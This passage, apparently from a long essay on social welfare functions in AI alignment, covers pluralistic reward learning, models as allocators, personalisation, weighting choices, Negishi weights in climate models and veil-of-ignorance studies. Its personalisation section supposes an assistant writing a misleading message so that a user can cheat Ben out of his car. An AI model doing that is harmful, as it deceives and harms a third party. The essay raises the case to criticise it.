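Bakker and colleagues used the welfare function to choose among finished statements, but later work builds it into training. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, record which party made each comparison and learn separate rewards for each party. They assume that a few common patterns underlie all the parties' preferences, so data from one party help to estimate another's rewards. They judge each policy by a pessimistic estimate of social welfare, based on the rewards that are plausible given the data. This prevents a policy from winning just because the data about it are scarce. The designer can maximise average, Nash or minimum welfare,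 and the method produces one policy for everyone.

Zhong and colleagues use three options to explain the benefit of modeling each party's rewards separately. Half of the population gets rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 from A, B and C, and the other half gets 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons are evenly split for every pair, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise. With separate rewards, both Nash welfare and the minimum select B, but the average does not, because it is 0.5 for all three options. The designer therefore needs a rule that ranks compromises higher, as well as separate rewards.

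Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF, also from 2024, does not require a record of the parties, which is useful when developers don't know which divisions matter. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the method learns a mixture of several reward models from the choices and then maximises the lowest of their rewards. But it protects the groups the algorithm finds, and someone with unusual tastes may end up in a group whose average preferences differ greatly from their own. Zhong and colleagues avoid that uncertainty by taking the list of parties as given, so somebody has to draw it up.

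Both methods make the aggregation easier to criticise than in pooled RLHF, because people can see the rule. But they have the problems of whichever rule they use. Nash welfare and the minimum, for example, need a meaningful zero. A party can also gain by misreporting its preferences, and Zhong and colleagues assume that no party does this.

### Language models as allocators

People also ask trained models to divide resources. Their answers imply a trade-off between people, which may differ from the one their developers used in training. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this by giving models and people the same task of dividing indivisible goods, and sometimes money, among individuals with conflicting preferences. It uses the human choices as the standard of comparison, although people's sense of fairness may also be mistaken.

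In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared first-person fairness judgments from a broad set of models and from people on matched scenarios. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people did, but also acted more in their own interest. Their judgments changed with how the researchers presented the information, and fine-tuning on current datasets did little to bring them closer to human judgments.

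The effect of presentation is the most troubling of these results for anyone who wants to allocate with a model. A welfare function gives the same answer whenever the welfare vectors are the same, but a model that responds to wording may favour Ana under one description of a case and Ben under another. It is safer to use the language model to collect information about people's needs and an explicit rule to compute the division.

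### Personalisation

If Ana and Ben want different answers, a developer can give each of them a different model, or one model that adapts to their stated preferences. In the example of detail and humour, Ana would always get detailed, funny answers and Ben brief, plain ones. Her welfare would be 3 and his 1.75, which is more than either gets under any rule in the table. Their preferences conflicted only because they had to share a policy. When an answer affects only the person who asked, personalisation is clearly better than any compromise.

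Modeling each person's preferences separately requires enough data about each person. The annotators in Community Alignment made an average of 57 comparisons each, and the linear model of each person's preferences still mispredicted about a quarter of their other choices. A model that also learns from similar users may work better for someone who has made only a few comparisons.

More data doesn't help when the output is shared. A group that wants a joint statement needs one text, and a hospital with one kidney can't give it to every patient whose personal model recommends a transplant. Limited computing time raises the same problem, since longer answers for Ana may mean slower ones for Ben.

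An answer that only one user sees can still affect other people. If Ana asks her assistant for a misleading message to persuade Ben to sell his car cheaply, a model that fits her preferences perfectly will write it. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the model has direct alignment without social alignment. It gives Ben's welfare a weight of zero, so it may harm him even when a harmless alternative would serve Ana equally well.

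Developers can still let users personalise the tone, length and humour of their own answers, while a shared rule governs whatever affects others. Ana could then have as many jokes as she likes, but the rule for messages to Ben would also have to include his welfare.

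## The ethical choices in selecting a point

Whoever writes the rule that protects Ben when Ana's assistant sends him a message must decide whose welfare counts, what level of welfare counts as zero, how much weight each person gets, how much priority the worse off receive, and which losses no benefit to others can justify. A designer who never considers these questions still makes these choices, usually by accepting a default.

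### Who is in the welfare vector

People are usually excluded by omission rather than by an explicit line of code. They are left out because they are not registered users, no labeller resembles them, or nobody wrote a reward function for them. The default favours customers and gives everyone else a weight of zero.

In the time-sharing example, suppose the machines are noisy and a full working day reduces the welfare of a neighbour, Carla, by 30 units. If the vector contains only Ana and Ben, leaving the system idle for a fifth of the day is wasteful, because it yields (40, 20) when (50, 25) is better for both. If Carla has the third entry, the two vectors are (40, 20, −24) and (50, 25, −30), and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so leaving her out hides a trade-off.

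Designers usually account for future people with a discount rate, which weights people's welfare by when they live. At 1.5% a year, a person's welfare a century from now counts for about 23% as much as it would today. At 0.1%, it counts for about 90%. In reinforcement learning, engineers often choose the discount factor to make training stable. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a benefit that arrives in a year counts for less than 3% as much as it would today, even if it goes to somebody else. One good reason to discount is that the benefit may never arrive, but the designer should then estimate that probability directly.

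A policy can also change how many people will exist. If ten people each have a welfare of 8 and an eleventh would have 7, adding that person raises the total from 80 to 87 and lowers the average from 8 to about 7.9. A designer whose system affects population must therefore choose between the total and the average.

Animals cannot label answers or bid for computing time, so a system that learns welfare from choices leaves them out. To include them, somebody must estimate their welfare, and the effect of including them depends heavily on the welfare function. Suppose a system manages a farm with one farmer and 1,000 hens, and each hen has a hundredth of the farmer's weight. In a weighted sum, the hens together count ten times as much as the farmer. If the system maximises the minimum instead, the worst-off hen may determine every decision. A designer could reasonably respond by setting a separate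 minimum welfare level for the hens. Giving them a weight of zero because their welfare is difficult to measure would be harder to defend.

### What counts as zero

Designers often set the baseline in a step that looks purely technical, such as subtracting a reference policy's score from every reward. The choice of baseline can change which policy maximizes Nash welfare, but not which one maximizes the sum.

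Suppose the system replaces an older one that gave Ana 40 and Ben 10. If the designer measures only gains over those levels, Nash welfare becomes (a − 40)(b − 10), and the best point on the frontier moves from (50, 25) to (60, 20). Ana gets more of the new system's time because the old one served her better. If the old system had already reached (60, 20), neither could gain without the other losing, and a rule against losses would keep the system there permanently.

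A baseline of current welfare favours whoever is already doing well. It has some justification, because people plan around what they have and a sudden loss can hurt more than a missed gain. That is a reason to phase in changes, but it doesn't give people who are better off a lasting claim to a larger share. The alternative baselines are what each person would have without any system or under an equal division. Equal division is easier to defend when the system is a shared resource that none of them built.

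### Equal weights are a choice

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that using uniform weights or a plain average is already a choice about how to distribute benefits. In their main example, a developer who maximises accuracy is in effect maximising a welfare function in which a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone and everyone has the same weight.

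One of Rosenfeld and Xu's cases is a school that uses predictions to choose pupils for help with an exam. Suppose one model is right about 95% of 900 pupils from the town and 50% of 100 pupils from villages, while another is right about 90% of both groups. The first is more accurate overall, at 90.5% against 90%. But if a correct prediction does twice as much good for a village pupil, and so counts double, the first model scores 955 and the second 990. The default of maximising accuracy favours the larger group, because a small improvement for 900 people outweighs a large one for 100. Asking pupils how much they have at stake would help, although Rosenfeld and Xu warn that pupils may exaggerate.

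Averages can also hide unequal weights. If a developer averages over rows of data, someone who used the service fifty times counts fifty times as much as someone who used it once. Rolf and colleagues add up individual welfare because doing so is standard in social science, and leave other welfare functions to later work. That is sensible in a paper about noisy predictions, but a hospital or lender that adopts the method needs a better reason than convention for adding up welfare.

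Equal weight for each person is still the best starting point, since any departure requires an explanation of why one person's welfare matters more, such as Ana having paid for the machines. Being badly off is a poor reason for a larger fixed weight, because Ben would keep the extra weight after his situation improved. A welfare function with curved indifference curves handles this better, because his priority falls as his welfare rises.

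### How much priority the worse off receive

An engineer who takes the logarithm of every reward to reduce the influence of a few extreme values has switched from the sum to Nash welfare. The default, averaging the raw rewards, gives no priority to the worse off. In the time-sharing example, it favours Ana, who gets more from each hour.

Climate economists make the same choice when they set the elasticity of marginal utility, η, which determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. Adding up utilities with elasticity η ranks distributions of consumption the same way as a power mean with p = 1 − η. At η = 1.5, a common setting, p is −0.5, and an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes a quarter as much.

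That factor of eight can have two sources. An extra dollar may add less to a rich person's welfare, or a gain in welfare may matter more when it goes to someone worse off. A designer should keep the two apart to avoid counting the same concern twice. If welfare is the square root of income, a dollar raises a person's welfare twice as much when their income is a quarter as large. Maximising the power mean of welfare with p = 0.5 then increases the relative value of that dollar from 2 to about 2.8. This may be the right amount of priority, but it combines a fact about money with a moral judgment.

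### Floors and rights

Floors appear in a specification as constraints, filters and rules about what the system must refuse. A company has the most reason to add floors that protect it from lawsuits, so people who are unlikely to sue are the least likely to have a floor.

A floor on Ben's welfare does not protect his rights. The system may still read his private messages if that helps to serve him, which a right to privacy would forbid.

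Floors can conflict. On the time-sharing frontier, guaranteeing Ana and Ben 40 each would take 120% of the day, so the designer must decide beforehand whether to lower one floor first or both in proportion, to 33.3. Almost any action also has some chance of pushing somebody below a floor, so a system that must avoid every such chance may be unable to act. A designer who instead requires the system to respect the floor 99.9% of the time accepts one breach in a thousand in return for the system's other benefits. This is often reasonable, but it means that even a floor described as absolute allows some breaches, and the people it protects should know how much risk the designer has accepted.

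### Negishi weights in climate models

In one documented case from climate economics, a technical choice of weights contained an ethical judgment that few users noticed. Economists estimate how far to cut emissions using integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with one of the climate. Several well-known models, including William Nordhaus's RICE, divide the world into regions and maximise a weighted sum of regional welfare. If every person had the same weight and the model could move money between regions, this sum would be highest with equal incomes everywhere, because an extra dollar raises a poor person's welfare more than a rich person's.

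To prevent this, modellers use Negishi weights. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility (the welfare they would get from one more dollar). *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the procedure. Modellers first run the model without weights or trade. They then calculate the inverse of marginal utility for each region and period, and run the model again with these numbers as weights.

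In a hypothetical world of two regions with equal populations, the North has an income of $40,000 per person and the South has $10,000. If welfare is the logarithm of income, an extra dollar does four times as much good in the South. With equal weights, total welfare is highest when everyone has $25,000. The Negishi weights are 4 for the North and 1 for the South, which exactly cancels the difference, so no transfer in either direction can raise the weighted sum and the existing incomes look optimal. If the incomes had been $49,000 and $1,000, the weights would have been 49 and 1, and those incomes would have looked optimal too. In each case, the weights set the slope of the social indifference curve so that it touches the frontier at the existing distribution.

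The weights also affect choices that involve no transfer. Suppose a cut in emissions costs each person in the North $300 and saves each person in the South $100 in climate damage. With equal weights, the cut is an improvement because the South gains 1% of its income and the North loses 0.75%. With Negishi weights, a dollar counts the same everywhere, so the cut is a net loss of $200. The model then adds up money as the compensation test does, and no compensation is paid.

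Stanton objects that these models treat human welfare as more valuable in rich regions. She also finds them inconsistent. When they compare generations, they count a dollar for less if it goes to richer people in the future, which weakens the case for acting now. When they compare regions today, they suppress the same principle. And since modellers usually describe the weights in terms such as equalising the "shadow price of capital", most people who use the results do not know about them. (One modeller, Alan Manne, was more direct, and called the weights "each region's dollar voting rights in the allocation of the world's resources".)

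The modellers defend the weights on several grounds. One group wrote that without them climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment", and that large transfers between regions seemed politically impossible. The weights also produce the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost. Nordhaus has argued that the calculation simulates markets and that, if the distribution of wealth is unjust, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties".

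Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, replies that if governments will not make large transfers, the modeller can add that as a constraint on the attainable set and still give everyone equal weight. This is convincing, because whether a transfer is feasible has no bearing on whose welfare matters more. Nordhaus's defence also works only for simulation. Anyone who recommends the resulting carbon price as the best one needs an ethical argument for the weights. Lang adds that the weights in RICE change over time in a way that distorts each region's choice between present and future, so the result is not even Pareto efficient.

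Lang then ran RICE with both sets of weights and no transfers. The table gives the results for a discount rate of 1.5%, with prices in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Weights and prices | US price in 2025 | African price in 2025 | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 | $25 | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, one world price | $29 | $29 | 2.93°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $338 | $5 | 2.60°C |

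If every region must pay the same carbon price, equal weights raise it by only about 15%. A single price leaves little room to favour the poor, because raising it also increases costs in poor regions. When prices may differ, the model sets them so that cutting the last tonne reduces welfare by the same amount in every region. The US price is then nearly 70 times Africa's, about the same as the ratio of their Negishi weights, and total emissions over the full model period are 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

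Lang proves for two regions that equal weights raise the single carbon price only if the poorer region wants a higher price than the richer one. In RICE, Africa suffers the most damage relative to its economy and would choose a price of $64, compared with $30 for the US. When Lang removed Africa from the equally weighted sum, the price path was almost the same as with Negishi weights, so much of the effect comes from Africa's weight. The figures come from a single model that ignores inequality within regions and uncertainty about the climate. If there is one world price, the weight on future people matters more than the weights on regions. Cutting the discount rate to 0.1% raises the Negishi price from $25 to $100.

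Stanton suggests, among other remedies, that modellers publish results with and without the weights, and developers of AI systems could do the same. A developer repeats the Negishi procedure by adjusting the weights until a system reproduces the current allocation and then reporting that allocation as optimal.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

Harsanyi proposed a way to choose impartially that is separate from his aggregation theorem. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's circumstances and tastes, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. If the observer's utility equals the welfare of whoever they turn out to be, they maximise average welfare and give Ana the whole day. An observer who dislikes risk, and evaluates gambles by the square root of welfare, picks (66.7, 16.7) instead, so Ben's share depends on the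 observer's attitude to risk. The observer must also judge whether being Ana is better than being Ben, so the method relies on comparisons of welfare that must come from elsewhere.

Rawls's original position also hides people's identities, but the people in it do not know the odds of ending up in any particular place in society. They must be able to live with the principles they choose even if they turn out to be among the worst off. Rawls concluded that they would make the worst-off place as good as possible, which on the time-sharing frontier means choosing (33.3, 33.3). Harsanyi replied that people who know nothing about their place should treat every place as equally likely. The thought experiment cannot resolve this disagreement because Rawls and Harsanyi built different attitudes to uncertainty into it.

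*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that helps a group. The choice had real consequences for them. In one version, each participant harvested trees alongside three computer players. Some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones, so an hour of the assistant's help produced more for those who were already ahead. Participants chose whether the assistant should maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst off. Some knew which position they would have, while others chose behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing.

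People behind the veil more often chose to help the worst off. Attitudes to risk and political views did not adequately explain the difference. People behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often in their reasons, and they were more likely to keep their choice once they learned their position and had a selfish reason to change it.

The result about risk is evidence against the view that participants were betting cautiously on their own position, as Harsanyi's observer would. But they had only two principles to choose from and little to lose, so the studies don't show how much total welfare people would give up for the worst off. A veil also protects only people whose places the participants imagine they could occupy. If none of them can turn out to be Carla, they have no reason to consider the noise.

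### Bargaining and voting

Ana and Ben could instead negotiate, knowing who they are. John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining starts from a disagreement point, the welfare each would have if talks failed. Nash derived from a few axioms that they should maximise the product of their gains over that point, which leaves neither worse off than without a deal.

But bargaining favors whoever has more power. If Ana and Ben would get (40, 10) from the old system if they failed to agree, they settle on (60, 20). Suppose Ana can also lock Ben out of the old system, which would leave him with nothing. The disagreement point is then (40, 0) and the agreement moves to (70, 15), so she gains 10 units from a threat she never carries out. Bargaining theory may predict what self-interested people would agree to, but the outcome is fair only if the disagreement point is fair. Future people and animals cannot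 threaten anyone, so they get nothing unless somebody negotiates for them.

A vote gives everyone the same formal power, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. Two people out of three would choose (7, 7, 0) over (6, 6, 6), although the sum, the product and the minimum are all higher for (6, 6, 6). Choosing a better voting rule again requires deciding how to weigh people's welfare against each other. If the power mean is the standard, as in *Optimal Voting*, somebody must choose p before asking which rule is best.

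Discussion before a vote can correct factual mistakes and may produce an option that the designer missed. But it favours people with time and confidence, and it usually still ends in a vote or a compromise. Voting and discussion work best when the list of policies is short, their effects on each group are known, people who cannot attend have representatives, and the most important rights are already fixed so that a majority cannot remove them.

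### Learning a welfare function from past decisions

A designer could try to infer a welfare function from a trusted official's many past decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, by Kanad Pardeshi and colleagues, studies this approach, using public health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. Closing schools helped medically vulnerable people and harmed pupils and parents, so the officials' decisions may reveal how they balanced the interests of these groups. The method assumes that the official maximises a weighted power mean, and searches for the exponent p and the weights that best fit the official's choices.

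An official's choices about how to divide the system's day can narrow the range of p. Suppose she prefers (40, 20) to (80, 10). With equal weights, p must then be below 0. If she also prefers (50, 25) to (33.3, 33.3), p must be above −1. If the weights are unknown, however, Nash welfare with 55% of the weight on Ben fits both choices equally well. No weighted sum fits both, because the first choice requires Ana's weight to be less than 20% of the total and the second requires it to be more than a third.

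Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people if they are unknown. They tested the method with data from an American charity that delivers donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, valued possible recipients, based on features such as travel time and local poverty.

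Pardeshi and colleagues simulated the decisions in the test. They picked a p and random weights, generated noisy scores or comparisons from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover p and the weights. It did so more accurately with more data and less noise, though its estimates of p varied more when it learned from comparisons than from scores. The test shows that the method can recover a power mean when one exists, but not that any official has one or what the charity's staff care about.

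Even a perfect fit would describe an official's priorities without justifying them. An official may have favoured Ana because her neighbourhood complained more loudly, or because the law left no alternative. If a clinic has neglected poor patients for years, the learned weights for those patients will be low, and a system that maximises the learned function will continue the neglect. Negishi weights have the same defect, since they infer people's importance from existing arrangements. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitation raises ethical questions if the model has the wrong form, and argue that the axioms behind power means reduce this risk. Those axioms do not prevent a model with the right form from accurately learning unfair weights.

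Observed choices are more useful as a starting point for criticism. A designer can tell the official that her decisions imply a weight of 55% for Ben and ask whether she accepts it. If she can defend that weight to both Ana and Ben, the designer has a reason to use it in the system. If the weight surprises her, she may have found a mistake in her past decisions.

### When no option is best

All of these procedures assume that there is a best point to find. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) doubt this in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they matter about as much as each other, but neither is better and they are not equal. Careers in law and music may be on a par for someone choosing between them.

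A small improvement can distinguish options that are equally good from options that are on a par. If welfare is ranked by the product, (80, 10) and (20, 40) are equally good, so giving Ana one more unit in the first makes it better than the second. If the two were on a par, the extra unit might not make the first better. A welfare function can't represent parity because it gives every vector a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A designer who accepts parity can use a set of welfare functions and rank two policies only when every function in the set ranks them the same way. For instance, every power mean with p from −1 to 1 and equal weights ranks (40, 30) above (20, 40), but some of these functions rank (80, 10) above (20, 40) and others rank it below.

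Dobbe and colleagues extend Chang's theory from one person's choice to groups, where hard choices become political because members have different interests and unequal power. They reject the idea that human values already form a complete structure that a system only has to learn. In their view, developers should identify hard choices early and let the people affected settle them. They also want channels for dissent, because an objection can reveal that the specification is wrong. Under this approach, the system would present options, perhaps a portfolio of efficient policies, and explain how each would affect each person.

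Any action still selects a point. While a committee deliberates over how to divide tomorrow's computing hours, the system either stands idle, which gives Ana and Ben nothing, or continues with yesterday's split. Presenting options also shapes the outcome. A designer who offers only (100, 0) and (50, 25) has already ruled out every policy that favours Ben, and if Ana picks between them, the designer has handed the decision to her.

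This reply is correct, but it does not show that the options were comparable. Someone who chooses law over music has not proved that law was the better career. A system that has to pick between options on a par can do so without reporting that its choice maximises welfare. Unlike when there is a clear answer, it can also alternate between the options on different days, avoid steps that are hard to reverse, and reconsider when the people who lose out object.

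How much the system should leave to people depends on how much harm a delay would do. A city planning a bus route can spend months showing residents the alternatives. An ambulance service has to send its next vehicle now, so people have to agree on its dispatch rule in advance. They can still revise the rule when they see who has been waiting longest.
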